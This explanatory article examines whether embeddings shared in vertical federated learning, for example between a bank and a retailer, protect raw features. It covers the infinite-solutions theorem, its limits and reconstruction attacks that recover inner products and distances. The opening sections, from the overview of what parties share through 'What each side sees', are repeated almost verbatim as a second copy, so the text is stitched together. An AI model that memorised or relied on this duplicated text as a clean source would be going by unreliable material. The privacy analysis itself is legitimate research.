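# Do shared embeddings protect raw data in vertical federated learning? The high-dimension argument and the reconstruction attacks that tested it

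## What do the parties in vertical learning share, and who could misuse it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold, without any of them handing the data over. Google introduced it in 2016 for mobile phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own user's data, and a central server combines the copies. Liu, Kang and colleagues, in their survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), call this horizontal federated learning because every phone holds the same kinds of features about different people. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features about the same people. Each party keeps its data and model to itself, and the parties exchange intermediate results of a joint calculation.

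The usual example of vertical federated learning is a bank and a retailer with the same customers. In *Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023), the bank holds each customer's credit history and the retailer holds their shopping history. Suppose the bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. It has the labels, which record whether past customers repaid, so it is called the active party. The retailer supplies only features and is called a passive party. There can be several passive parties, though the total is usually below five, according to *Vertical Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2022). The bank may pay the retailer for its contribution. Real deployments remain limited, according to *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025).

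### One round of training

Before training, the two companies must find the customers they share. They usually do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals the common customer IDs and hides the rest. The bank therefore learns which of its customers shop at the retailer. Below, n is the number of shared customers and x is the retailer's record for one of them, a list of d numbers.

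The simplest model is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Each company holds the weights for its own features only; the retailer's weights are θ. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *A Communication-Efficient Collaborative Learning Framework for Distributed Features*, describe a round on a small batch of customers that runs like this:

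1. The retailer computes z = θ·x for each customer in the batch and sends z to the bank. This is one number per customer.
2. The bank adds the weighted sum of its own features and applies the sigmoid, which gives a predicted probability p.
3. The bank compares p with the label y (1 if the customer repaid, 0 if not) and sends back g = p − y, the gradient of the error with respect to z.
4. The retailer averages g·x over the batch and moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. The bank does the same with its own weights.

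For example, the retailer might hold three features for a customer: monthly spending, scaled to 0.5; a loyalty card, coded 1 for yes; and returned goods, scaled to −0.2. With θ = (0.4, 0.3, −0.5), the retailer sends z = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the bank's features contribute 0.2, the total is 0.8 and p is about 0.69. The customer did repay, so the bank returns g = −0.31. With a learning rate of 0.1 and this customer as the whole batch, the retailer's weights become roughly (0.416, 0.331, −0.506). The bank has received only the 0.6. Many other combinations of records and weights would also have given 0.6, and the claim that embeddings are safe to share starts from this fact.

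A neural network works the same way with longer messages. The designers cut the network at some layer, the cut layer. Below the cut, each company runs a bottom model on its own features; above it, the bank alone runs the top model. What the retailer sends, the output of its bottom model, is the embedding. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning*, study the plainest version, in which the bottom model is a single layer of weights. The retailer's weights now form a matrix W with q rows and d columns, and the embedding z = Wx is a vector of q numbers. The bank adds its own vector to z, runs the top model and computes the error. It then sends back g, the gradient with respect to z, which also has q numbers. For a single record with learning rate η, the retailer's update is

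W ← W − η g xᵀ.

Logistic regression is the case q = 1, with θ as the only row of W. Cutting at the first layer does not reduce accuracy, because the two partial sums add up to exactly what one company with all the data would have computed.

Other designs put more layers in the bottom model, or concatenate the two embeddings, whereas Ye and colleagues add them. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning*, describe logistic regression and two kinds of split network with one procedure, in which a party sends its embedding, receives a gradient and updates its local model. Wei and colleagues expected deep, nonlinear bottom models to expose less than linear ones, because their embeddings are further from the raw features.

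### What each side sees

By the end of training, the bank has its own features, the labels, its own weights, the top model, and every embedding the retailer sent. It also knows which customer each embedding belongs to, so it can link any feature it recovers to one of its own customers. The bank never receives the retailer's records x or weights W. The retailer has its records, its weights, and the gradients the bank sent back, but not the bank's features or top model. The basic protocol sends these messages unencrypted, though encrypted versions exist.

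The parties keep exchanging data after training because the finished model is still in two pieces, so the bank needs the retailer for every new loan application. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes the usual routine: the active party broadcasts a customer ID, the passive parties return embeddings, and the top model produces the prediction.

Each party also knows things about the other that no message contains. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that both parties know the learning rate and the make-up of each batch. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) also assumes that the bank knows the names, types and value ranges of the retailer's features, which it may need to justify the model. Kang and colleagues assume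 that the parties share the structure of the bottom model, while Wei and colleagues treat it as a local secret. I think any of this could help an attacker. For example, knowing that a column can only be 0 or 1 rules out most of the records that would otherwise fit an embedding.

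## What do the parties in vertical learning share, and who could misuse it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold, without any of them handing the data over. Google introduced it in 2016 for mobile phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own user's data, and a central server combines the copies. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) calls this horizontal federated learning, because every phone holds the same kinds of features about different people. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features about the same people. Each party keeps its data and model to itself and exchanges the intermediate results of a joint calculation with the others.

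The usual example is a bank and a retailer with the same customers. In *Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023), the bank has each customer's credit history and the retailer has their shopping history. Suppose the bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. It knows which past customers repaid, and these known outcomes are the labels. The party with the labels is called the active party, so the bank is active and the retailer, which supplies only features, is passive. There can be several passive parties, but *Vertical Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2022) says there are usually fewer than five participants in total. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that real deployments remain limited.

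### One round of training

Before training, the two companies have to find the customers they share. They usually use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals the common customer IDs and hides the rest. The bank therefore learns which of its customers shop at the retailer. Let n be the number of shared customers and x the retailer's record for one of them, a list of d numbers.

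The simplest model is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Each company holds the weights for its own features only; the retailer's weights are θ. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *A Communication-Efficient Collaborative Learning Framework for Distributed Features*, describe the exchange, which for a small batch of customers runs like this:

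1. The retailer computes z = θ·x for each customer in the batch and sends z to the bank. This is one number per customer.
2. The bank adds the weighted sum of its own features and applies the sigmoid, which gives a predicted probability p.
3. The bank compares p with the label y (1 if the customer repaid, 0 if not) and sends back g = p − y, the gradient of the error with respect to z.
4. The retailer averages g·x over the batch and moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. The bank does the same with its own weights.

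Suppose the retailer holds three features for a customer: monthly spending, scaled to 0.5; a loyalty card, coded 1 for yes; and returned goods, scaled to −0.2. With θ = (0.4, 0.3, −0.5), the retailer sends z = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the bank's features contribute 0.2, the total is 0.8 and p is about 0.69. The customer did repay, so the bank returns g = −0.31. At a learning rate of 0.1, and with this customer as the whole batch, the retailer's weights become roughly (0.416, 0.331, −0.506). The bank has received only the 0.6. The claim that embeddings are safe to share starts from the fact that many other records and weights would also have given 0.6.

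A neural network works the same way with longer messages. The designers cut the network at some layer, the cut layer. Below the cut, each company runs a bottom model on its own features; above it, the bank alone runs the top model. What the retailer sends, the output of its bottom model, is the embedding. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning*, study the plainest version, in which the bottom model is a single layer of weights. The retailer's weights now form a matrix W with q rows and d columns, and the embedding z = Wx is a vector of q numbers. The bank adds its own vector to z, runs the top model and computes the error. It then sends back g, the gradient with respect to z, which also has q numbers. For a single record and a learning rate η, the retailer's update is

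W ← W − η g xᵀ.

Logistic regression is the case q = 1, with θ as the only row of W. Cutting at the first layer does not reduce accuracy, because the two partial sums add up to exactly what one company with all the data would have computed.

Other designs put more layers in the bottom model, or concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding them as Ye and colleagues do. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes logistic regression and two kinds of split network as one procedure, in which a party sends out its embedding, receives a gradient back and updates its own model. Wei and colleagues expected complex, nonlinear bottom models to expose less private information than linear ones.

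### What each side sees

By the end of training, the bank has its own features, the labels, its own weights, the top model and every embedding the retailer sent, but it never receives the retailer's records x or weights W. It also knows which customer each embedding belongs to, so it can link any feature it recovers to one of its own customers. The retailer has its records, its weights and the gradients the bank sent back, but never receives the bank's features, the labels or the top model. These messages are unencrypted in the basic protocol, though encrypted versions exist.

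The parties must keep communicating after training because each holds only part of the finished model. The bank therefore needs the retailer for every new loan application. In the process that *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes, the active party broadcasts a customer ID, the passive parties return embeddings, and the top model produces the prediction.

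Each side also knows things about the other that no message contains. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) treats the learning rate and the make-up of each batch as common knowledge. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adds the names, types and value ranges of the retailer's features, which the bank often needs to justify the model. Kang and colleagues assume that the parties share the structure of the bottom model, while Wei and colleagues count it as a local secret. Any of this knowledge can help an attacker. For example, knowing that a column can only be 0 or 1 rules out almost all the records that would otherwise fit an embedding.

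Labels can leak in the other direction. In the worked example, g is negative exactly when the customer repaid, so the retailer can read the label from the sign of g. A passive party can also infer labels from its own trained bottom model, as *VTarbel* (2025) notes in its review of attacks.

The bank's features are much safer from the retailer. Kang and colleagues consider them extremely hard to infer because the retailer receives only gradients from the bank. The usual attacker is therefore the bank, trying to infer the retailer's features.

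### Three quantities called "dimension"

Arguments about whether embeddings leak rely heavily on the word "dimension", which can refer to three quantities. The feature dimension d is the number of private values the retailer holds for each customer. This count can be ambiguous because a network usually takes in a category as a row of 0s and 1s, so a marital-status column with four options becomes four inputs. The embedding width q is the number of values the retailer sends per customer, which the network's designer chooses. The number of records n is the number of customers on the shared list.

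The embedding width, d, and the number of columns the passive party holds can vary independently. In *UIFV*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on a census table of 32,561 people and 14 columns, and gave the passive party half the columns. The attacker received an embedding of 100 numbers for each person, far more than the number of columns to recover, whereas logistic regression would have sent one number. The 2019 safety claim by Liu and colleagues sets a condition only on d, which must be at least 2.

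### Where the attacker stands

Two banks with the same embeddings may differ greatly in their ability to exploit them. An honest-but-curious bank follows the protocol and studies what it receives. A malicious bank departs from the protocol, for example by sending false gradients that steer the retailer's weights to its advantage. Hu and colleagues call the first a passive adversary and the second an active adversary. These names can be confusing in vertical learning, because a passive adversary can be the active party.

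How much the bank knows about the bottom model matters at least as much. Luo and colleagues assume that it knows the weights, reasoning that the parties release the trained model to one another to check and interpret it. Most reconstruction attacks on machine-learning models assume this kind of access, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of the subject. Yang and colleagues object that companies in vertical learning are often reluctant to share model details. They consider a bank that cannot see the weights but can query the model, obtaining the embedding of a record whose contents it knows. They find such queries reasonable in vertical learning, but it is not obvious how the bank would make them, because an ordinary prediction request contains a customer ID and no feature values. The bank would need customers whose shopping data it already had, or some way to put invented customers into the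 retailer's database.

An attacker might also have auxiliary data, meaning records that resemble the retailer's or come from it. Luo and colleagues think a bank would struggle to collect any. *VMask* (2025), which proposes a defence for labels, names two sources an active party could use, online data marketplaces and the passive party's records left over after ID matching. Yang and colleagues add a cruder one, an insider at the retailer who leaks a few real records.

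During training, the bank receives a new embedding of a customer each time that customer appears in a batch, but W keeps changing. At prediction time W is fixed, so every embedding comes from the same weights, but the bank usually gets only one per request. Luo and colleagues assume that a secure protocol hides the embeddings, so the bank receives the final prediction scores instead.

| Study | Conduct | Bottom-model weights | Auxiliary data | Phase |
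|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Honest-but-curious | Unknown | None, but some features are yes-or-no | Training |
| Hu and colleagues | Both kinds | Unknown | None | Training |
| Luo and colleagues | Honest-but-curious | Known | None, but may know feature types and ranges | Prediction |
| Yang and colleagues, with queries | Honest-but-curious | Unknown, but queryable | Similar records, or invented ones | Either |
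| Yang and colleagues, without queries | Honest-but-curious | Unknown | Similar records, or a few leaked ones | Either |

An attack that needs the retailer's weights poses little threat if the retailer keeps them private. The attacks in the table's other rows are harder to dismiss, though each still relies on some knowledge of the data or the protocol.

### How researchers score a reconstruction

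Suppose the bank produces a guess x̂ of the retailer's record x. For yes-or-no and categorical features, the natural score is exact match, the share of values the bank guessed correctly. Averages over many columns can mislead because, as Ye and colleagues point out, recovering a single feature, such as gender, is already a privacy breach.

For continuous features, the common score is the mean squared error per feature, (1/nd) Σ‖x − x̂‖², where n is the number of records under attack and d is the number of features being reconstructed. A lower error means a better reconstruction, but the number means little without a baseline. If a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attacker who always guesses 0.5 gets an error of about 0.083 without using the embeddings. *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) warns that scores depend so heavily on the data that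 one could build a dataset to make a chosen attack look good.

Researchers often simulate vertical learning by cutting images in two; Yang and colleagues gave each party half of every image. Two scores are most commonly used to compare a reconstructed image with the original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, 10·log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value, so a higher score means a closer match. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images.

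Neither PSNR nor SSIM, two measures of image similarity, reliably measures lost privacy. *LOKI* (2023), which describes an attack on horizontal federated learning, includes a reconstruction whose PSNR was higher against the wrong original (16.45) than against the right one (12.04). SSIM picked the right one, with 0.88 against 0.17. But Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, asked people whether they could recognise reconstructed images, then ranked 14 models by how much each leaked. The ranking by SSIM agreed only weakly with the human one, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.29, so a model that looks safe by SSIM may still leak recognisable images.

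People can judge a reconstructed image by looking at it, but in the tables a bank and a retailer hold, a made-up row for a 41-year-old with a loyalty card looks just as believable as a real one. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022), which attacked tables in horizontal federated learning, therefore scores the share of columns recovered. A category counts as correct if it matches, and a number if it falls within a set tolerance. The score depends heavily on that tolerance. Yang and colleagues scaled each continuous column to run from −1 to 1 and accepted any guess within 0.2 of the true value. For a balance between 0 and €100,000, a guess that is €10,000 out would count as correct.

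Random guessing also accounts for much of the measured accuracy. On census data, Vero and colleagues found that drawing each value at random according to how common it is in its column was 58% accurate for batches of 32 people. Their attack was 79% accurate, about 21 points higher. For batches of 128, the attack reached only 71%, against 61% for guessing. But an attacker can find the more reliable values by running the reconstruction many times and checking where the runs agree. For the quarter of values with the most agreement, accuracy was above 93%, and picking them out required no access to the true records.

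## Why was it argued that shared results cannot reveal the data?

The simplest argument for safety generalises the loan example, where many records and weights could give the result 0.6. The bank has one equation, z = θ·x, and knows neither θ nor x. In *Secure Bilevel Asynchronous Vertical Federated Learning with Backward Updating*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021) state as a lemma that an attacker who knows only z faces infinitely many solutions.

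The proof by Zhang and colleagues constructs other weights θ and features x that give the same product θ·x. If the retailer holds one feature, multiplying its weight by any nonzero number u and dividing the feature by u leaves the product unchanged. If the retailer holds two or more, rotating or reflecting x and θ in the same way also leaves it unchanged, because such an orthogonal transformation preserves lengths and angles. Their protocol adds a random number to each embedding, but colluding parties can sometimes remove it by pooling what they know. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the lemma that even then, these parties cannot work out the exact features.

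The lemma covers one customer in one round, but during training the bank receives a series of numbers about the same customer. Suppose the retailer has one feature, x = 3, with weight θ = 2, and sends 6. A retailer with x = 6 and θ = 1 would also send 6, so the bank would return the same gradient. If each retailer then subtracts 0.1·x from its weight, the one with x = 3 has weight 1.7 and sends 5.1, while the one with x = 6 has weight 0.4 and sends 2.4, so the bank can tell them apart after two rounds. Hu and colleagues show that a bank can recover a single feature up to its sign if the batches are small enough.

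### Counting equations and unknowns

*Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) extended the count to a whole training run. It removes the coordinator that both companies had to trust in earlier designs, and the retailer sends its embeddings to the bank unencrypted. One round over all n customers gives the bank n equations, but there are (n + 1)·d unknowns, made up of n·d feature values and d weights. With 1,000 customers and 10 features, the bank has 1,000 equations for 10,010 unknowns and cannot solve them.

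Each further round adds n equations but only d unknowns, the retailer's updated weights. After r rounds the bank has n·r equations and (n + r)·d unknowns. If there are more customers than features, there are at least as many equations as unknowns once r reaches n·d/(n − d). In the example this takes 11 rounds, which give 11,000 equations and 10,110 unknowns. Yang, Ren and colleagues conclude that the bank could then solve for the retailer's data. They still call their protocol secure in practice, provided the parties check such boundary conditions. But with many more customers than features, the threshold is barely above d rounds, so by this count almost any real training run would let the bank recover all of the retailer's data.

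The count is misleading because many of the equations are redundant. Put the retailer's records in a table X with n rows and d columns, and its weights from all r rounds in a matrix Θ with d rows and r columns. The bank receives the product XΘ. For any invertible d × d matrix A, the records XA and the weights A⁻¹Θ give exactly the same product. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves it unchanged. These equations alone therefore cannot identify X, however many rounds there are.

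They leave out one thing the bank knows, the rule that produces each round's weights from the previous round's. The bank used that rule to tell x = 3 from x = 6. A proof that a whole training run is safe must therefore show that the data could be changed in a way the bank cannot detect, even after the weights change.

### What "secure" meant

Liu and colleagues considered whether shared results could reveal raw data in their 2019 paper on FedBCD, an algorithm that saves communication by letting each party take several training steps between exchanges. They thought it easy to show that one round was safe, since it reduces a whole record to one number. They were unsure whether raw data would leak after thousands or millions of rounds, because all the messages come from the same records and from weights that depend on one another.

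They define a method as secure if infinitely many datasets would have produced exactly the messages that the other parties saw, for any number of rounds, so the bank cannot single out the real one. They present this definition as in line with older work on joint data analysis. *Privacy Preserving Association Rule Mining in Vertically Partitioned Data* (Vaidya and Clifton, 2002) looked for items that occur together when two parties hold different columns. Its protocol relied on the counting idea that neither party can solve k equations in more than k unknowns. *Privacy-Preserving Multivariate Statistical Analysis* (Du, Han and Chen, 2004) dealt with joint regression and classification, and accepted a protocol if infinitely many private inputs were consistent with what the other party received.

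Cryptographers usually set a stricter standard. *Cloud-based Quadratic Optimization with Partially Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) gives the standard definition for honest-but-curious parties, which requires that each party be able to simulate everything it sees using only its own input and output. Any further information is a breach, even if it is not enough to single out the private data. A bank that should end up with only its share of the model and the predictions could not simulate the retailer's embeddings, so sending them unencrypted fails this definition even if infinitely many datasets fit them.

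Liu and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker definition, which they call practical and heuristic, because it allows much faster protocols. Encrypting the messages adds a lot of communication, and adding noise to them reduces accuracy.

### Rotating the data and the weights

Suppose the retailer has two features for a customer, x = (3, 4), and weights θ = (1, 2). It sends z = 3 + 8 = 11. Turning both vectors by 90 degrees gives x′ = (−4, 3) and θ′ = (−2, 1), and a retailer with these values would also send 8 + 3 = 11. The bank would return the same gradient in both cases. If the learning rate times the gradient is 0.1, each retailer subtracts 0.1 times its record from its weights. The real weights become (0.7, 1.6) and the turned ones become (−1.6, 0.7), which is again the real vector turned by 90 degrees. The next message is therefore 8.5 in both cases, as 2.1 + 6.4 for the real values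 and 6.4 + 2.1 for the turned ones. The messages continue to match throughout training, so the bank cannot use them to tell the two records apart.

Liu and colleagues' infinite-solutions theorem generalizes this to two or more parties whose embeddings add up to a single score, as in logistic regression. The proof compares the real retailer with an imaginary one.

1. Call the retailer's starting weights θ₀. Choose an orthogonal matrix U, other than the one that changes nothing, that leaves θ₀ where it is: Uθ₀ = θ₀.
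2. Give the imaginary retailer the record Ux wherever the real one has x. Its starting weights are also θ₀.
3. In the first round the imaginary retailer sends θ₀·Ux. Since θ₀ = Uθ₀, this equals Uθ₀·Ux, and because U preserves such products it equals θ₀·x. The bank receives the same numbers from both.
4. The bank computes its gradients g from these numbers, its own features and the labels. None of these differ, so it sends the same g to both.
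5. The real retailer updates its weights to θ₁ = θ₀ − η(average of g·x + λθ₀), where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The imaginary one computes Uθ₀ − η(average of g·Ux + λUθ₀), which is Uθ₁.
6. In the second round the imaginary retailer sends Uθ₁·Ux, which equals θ₁·x. The bank again receives the same numbers, so steps 4 and 5 apply to this round too, and by induction to every later one.

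The same reasoning covers the extra training steps that each party takes between exchanges in FedBCD, because those steps are also rotated by U. It also applies to hiding the bank's features from the retailer, since the retailer receives the same gradients if the bank's records and weights rotate together. The labels stay the same in that version of the proof, so it does not show whether they are safe.

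The theorem gives infinitely many datasets only if infinitely many matrices U leave θ₀ unchanged. Liu and colleagues construct these matrices by reflecting θ₀ onto the first coordinate axis, transforming the other d − 1 coordinates in any way that preserves lengths and angles, and reflecting back. With three features, this is like spinning a globe around the axis through θ₀, and each angle of rotation gives another dataset that fits.

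### How many features the proof needs

The theorem's condition is that the party's feature dimension is "larger than 2, i.e., d_k ≥ 2", which is inconsistent about whether a party with exactly two features qualifies. The construction in the proof requires d > 2. With two features, the only orthogonal transformation that keeps θ₀ in place and changes anything else is a reflection across the line through θ₀, so the proof gives only one other dataset.

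In the example, reflecting (3, 4) across the direction (1, 2) gives (1.4, 4.8). With weights (1, 2), that record also produces 11 and then 8.5, and no third record does. If the bank knows the starting weights are (1, 2), it can infer from the first message that x lies on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 11. The drop from 11 to 8.5 is 0.1 times the squared length of x, so x also lies on a circle of radius 5 around the origin. The line crosses the circle only at (3, 4) and (1.4, 4.8), so the bank has two candidates left instead of infinitely many.

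The paper later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing*, according to Tsinghua AIR's *FedBCD* (2022), a university news item. The conflicting condition quoted above is from the 2019 version.

Hu and colleagues obtain infinitely many datasets at d = 2 by also assuming that the bank does not know the retailer's starting weights. They can then rotate the starting weights along with the data, as in the 90-degree example. Any rotation of the plane works, so there are infinitely many possible datasets. Rotating the example by about 53 degrees clockwise, for instance, gives x = (5, 0) and θ = (2.2, 0.4), which also produce 11 and then 8.5. They present the theorem as a hardness result for an honest-but-curious bank that has worked out every embedding, and conclude that such a bank cannot determine the retailer's exact features.

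Whether the argument covers a retailer with two features therefore depends on how training starts. If the retailer privately draws its starting weights from a normal distribution with the same spread for each weight, (1, 2) and (−2, 1) are equally likely, even to a bank that knows the distribution. If the parties generate the starting weights from a seed they both know, the bank knows θ₀, and the only alternative left is the reflection. Starting from zero is safer than using a shared seed, even though the bank still knows the starting point, because every rotation leaves zero unchanged. With three or more features, infinitely many datasets fit the shared results in all these cases.

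### From one number to a whole embedding

Liu and colleagues say that their proof extends readily to neural networks. They allow each party any bottom model that the others do not know, provided the outputs are combined at the final prediction layer. If the bottom model passes its input through unchanged, the problem reduces to the linear one. But this establishes the result only for that trivial bottom model. A real network's hidden layers change during training, and the argument does not show that infinitely many other datasets would produce the same messages.

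Ye and colleagues supply a proper induction for the single-layer bottom model, z = Wx. Replace every record x by Ux and the starting weights W by WUᵀ, where Uᵀ is the transpose of U and undoes its rotation. The message becomes WUᵀUx = Wx, as before. The bank returns the same g, and the update gives

WUᵀ − η g (Ux)ᵀ = (W − η g xᵀ)Uᵀ,

which is the real retailer's new weight matrix multiplied by the same Uᵀ. The next round therefore starts in the same position. Their theorem sets no minimum for d, but the proof needs at least two features, because with one feature the only real choices for U are 1 and −1.

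This result is stronger than an argument from counting equations because it holds even when the equations outnumber the unknowns. Consider a retailer that holds 10 features for 1,000 customers and sends 100 numbers for each customer from a finished model. The bank has 100,000 equations and only 11,000 unknowns, made up of 10,000 feature values and 1,000 weights. By counting, it should be able to recover everything, but every rotation of the records still fits, so a wide embedding does not remove the ambiguity. The same substitution works for deeper bottom models whose first layer multiplies the whole record by a free matrix of weights, because the later layers receive the same input as before.

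The rotation argument does not work for every network. Liu and colleagues tested FedBCD on images of handwritten digits with convolutional bottom models, which apply the same small grid of weights at each position in the image. Rotating such a layer's weights generally destroys that pattern, so a bank that knows the model is convolutional could rule out the rotated version.

According to Ye and colleagues, the theorem also covers a malicious bank. Their proof places no condition on g, so the bank may send any gradients. However it chooses them, it has received identical messages from the real retailer and the rotated one, so it sends both the same false gradient and gets identical replies. This holds only if the bank receives nothing but the embeddings. In the protocol of Yang, Ren and colleagues, the bank also decrypts the retailer's weight gradient, the sum of g·x over the customers. This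 gradient rotates with the data, so the bank could use it to tell the two retailers apart. The retailer therefore masks it with random numbers. Yang, Ren and colleagues note that without this masking, the bank could learn every record after n rounds.

Ye and colleagues also claim that the theorem extends to other training methods, including momentum, RMSprop and Adam, because their updates depend only on past gradients. This is correct for momentum, which adds up past gradients, since rotating each gradient rotates their sum in the same way. The same reasoning does not carry over to RMSprop and Adam, because they divide each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, and a rotation mixes the weights together.

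Adam's first step moves each weight that has a nonzero gradient by the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. In the running example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a positive g, the weights (1, 2) for x = (3, 4) become (0.9, 1.9), and the next message is 10.3. For the rotated record (5, 0), the weights (2.2, 0.4) become (2.1, 0.4), because the second weight's gradient is zero. The next message is 10.5, so the bank can now tell the two records apart. Reordering the features or flipping their signs still leaves the messages unchanged, but there are only finitely many ways to do that.

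Penalties can cause the same problem. The squared-length penalty in FedBCD is harmless because rotation preserves length. But one of the two penalties Zhang and colleagues use for logistic regression, the sum of w²/(1 + w²) over the individual weights w, can change under rotation. The proof fails in these cases, which removes the guarantee but does not by itself give the bank a way to recover the data.

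### How later work used the result

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, an attacker with prior knowledge of the data may be able to eliminate some of the alternative datasets or learn statistical information about the real one. They cite Du, Han and Chen, and Vaidya and Clifton for this. They add that it is "still impossible to infer the exact raw data", which their theorem does not establish. The theorem proves that infinitely many datasets fit the messages, but does not show how many of them also fit what the attacker already knows. Ye and colleagues point out that such knowledge can cut the number drastically, even to one, and their attack on yes-or-no features relies on this.

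They also suggest that the impossibility of recovering arbitrary features partly explains why so few researchers had tried to attack features in vertical learning, and why those who did made strong assumptions. Other papers treated the matter as settled. In *Achieving Model Fairness in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2021) train models whose errors fall more evenly on groups such as men and women. In their protocol, each party sends a server the product of its weights and features. They write that sharing these products "has been verified to be privacy-preserving" as long as the data and weights stay undisclosed, citing the FedBCD paper among others. Their own security analysis covers only the messages that the fairness method adds, which might reveal labels or group membership. They apply the same test as before, arguing that infinitely many values would explain each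 message.

The citation leaves out both the caveat about prior knowledge and the condition on the number of features. The condition matters in the experiment on the Compas data, which contain people's demographic and criminal records. Liu, Fan and colleagues give 16 of the 26 features to the active party and divide the rest equally among five passive parties, so each has two. With two features, the FedBCD proof guarantees only one alternative dataset. But their algorithm starts from zero weights, so for their linear model every rotation of a party's data still fits the shared results, and infinitely many datasets are possible. At the end of the paper, they suggest using differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise, to protect the messages the server sends against attackers with auxiliary data.

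## What does the proof leave unprotected?

The infinite-solutions theorem shows that the bank cannot work out the retailer's exact records from the embeddings alone, but it doesn't limit how closely the bank can estimate them. Suppose a clinic publishes every patient's weight to the nearest gram. Infinitely many exact weights round to 71,400 grams, for example, so the clinic meets the definition of security that Liu and colleagues used for FedBCD, even though anyone can read each patient's weight to within half a gram.

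A stronger definition compares what an attacker believes before and after seeing the messages. Under perfect secrecy, the strictest definition of this kind, those beliefs stay the same. If the bank thought a customer had a 30% chance of holding a loyalty card, it still thinks so after receiving the embedding. Differential privacy, which Hu and colleagues add to vertical logistic regression, allows a limited change by capping how much one person's record can alter the probability of any message. The designer chooses the cap.

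The theorem contains no such cap, and a larger feature dimension does not strengthen it. It guarantees infinitely many possible datasets whether a retailer has three features or three million. It also does not show how much those datasets have in common.

### What a rotation preserves

Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, reach the same result as Ye and colleagues for a single-layer bottom model, finding that a server without prior information can recover the data "only up to an arbitrary orthogonal transformation". Such a transformation, for example a rotation, preserves lengths and angles, so the server can still recover the distance between any two records and their inner product (the sum of their products, feature by feature).

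If three customers have the records (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0), rotating them by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), (−3, 4) and (0, 5). The values change, but the first two customers are still about 1.4 apart, and the first and third about 4.5 apart. Identical records still match after the rotation, and an unusual customer remains unusual.

Researchers in privacy-preserving data mining studied this situation a decade before Google introduced federated learning. In their scheme, a company would multiply all its records by one secret rotation and publish the result for outsiders to analyse. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006) explain in *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining* that this was appealing because k-means clustering and nearest-neighbour classification give exactly the same results on the rotated records as on the originals.

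In vertical learning, this property helps the attacker. A bank with a rotated copy of the retailer's records could group the customers exactly as the retailer could, and it would know who they are. If it learned from another source that one customer buys supplies for a medical condition, it could suspect the same of customers with nearly identical records.

### How training reveals inner products

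The bank can obtain these inner products from the weight updates. Suppose that one round of logistic regression trains on a single customer t. The retailer's weights change by −η g_t x_t, so the message for any customer i changes by

z_i(new) − z_i(old) = −η g_t (x_t · x_i).

The bank chose g_t and receives both messages. If it also knows the learning rate η, as Hu and colleagues assume, it can divide and obtain x_t · x_i.

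In the earlier example, where η g is 0.1, the drop from 11 to 8.5 revealed the first customer's squared length, 25. The value sent for a second customer, whose record is (4, 3), falls from 10 to 7.6 in the same update, so the inner product of the two records is 24. Once a later round trains on the second customer, the bank also learns that their record has length 5. It can then compute the squared distance between the records as 25 + 25 − 48 = 2, so it knows that the two customers shop alike but not what either buys.

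*Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* (2021) shows that in vertical linear regression, an attacker can derive a quadratic equation in the victim's features from two successive rounds on the same batch. The analysis for logistic regression is almost the same.

Larger batches slow the bank down. With s customers in a batch, the message for customer i changes by −(η/s) times the sum of g_j (x_j · x_i) over the batch, which gives the bank one equation in s unknown inner products. A customer also tends to appear only once in each pass through the data, so the change between two of their messages includes the effect of every batch in between. But each further pass gives the bank new equations.

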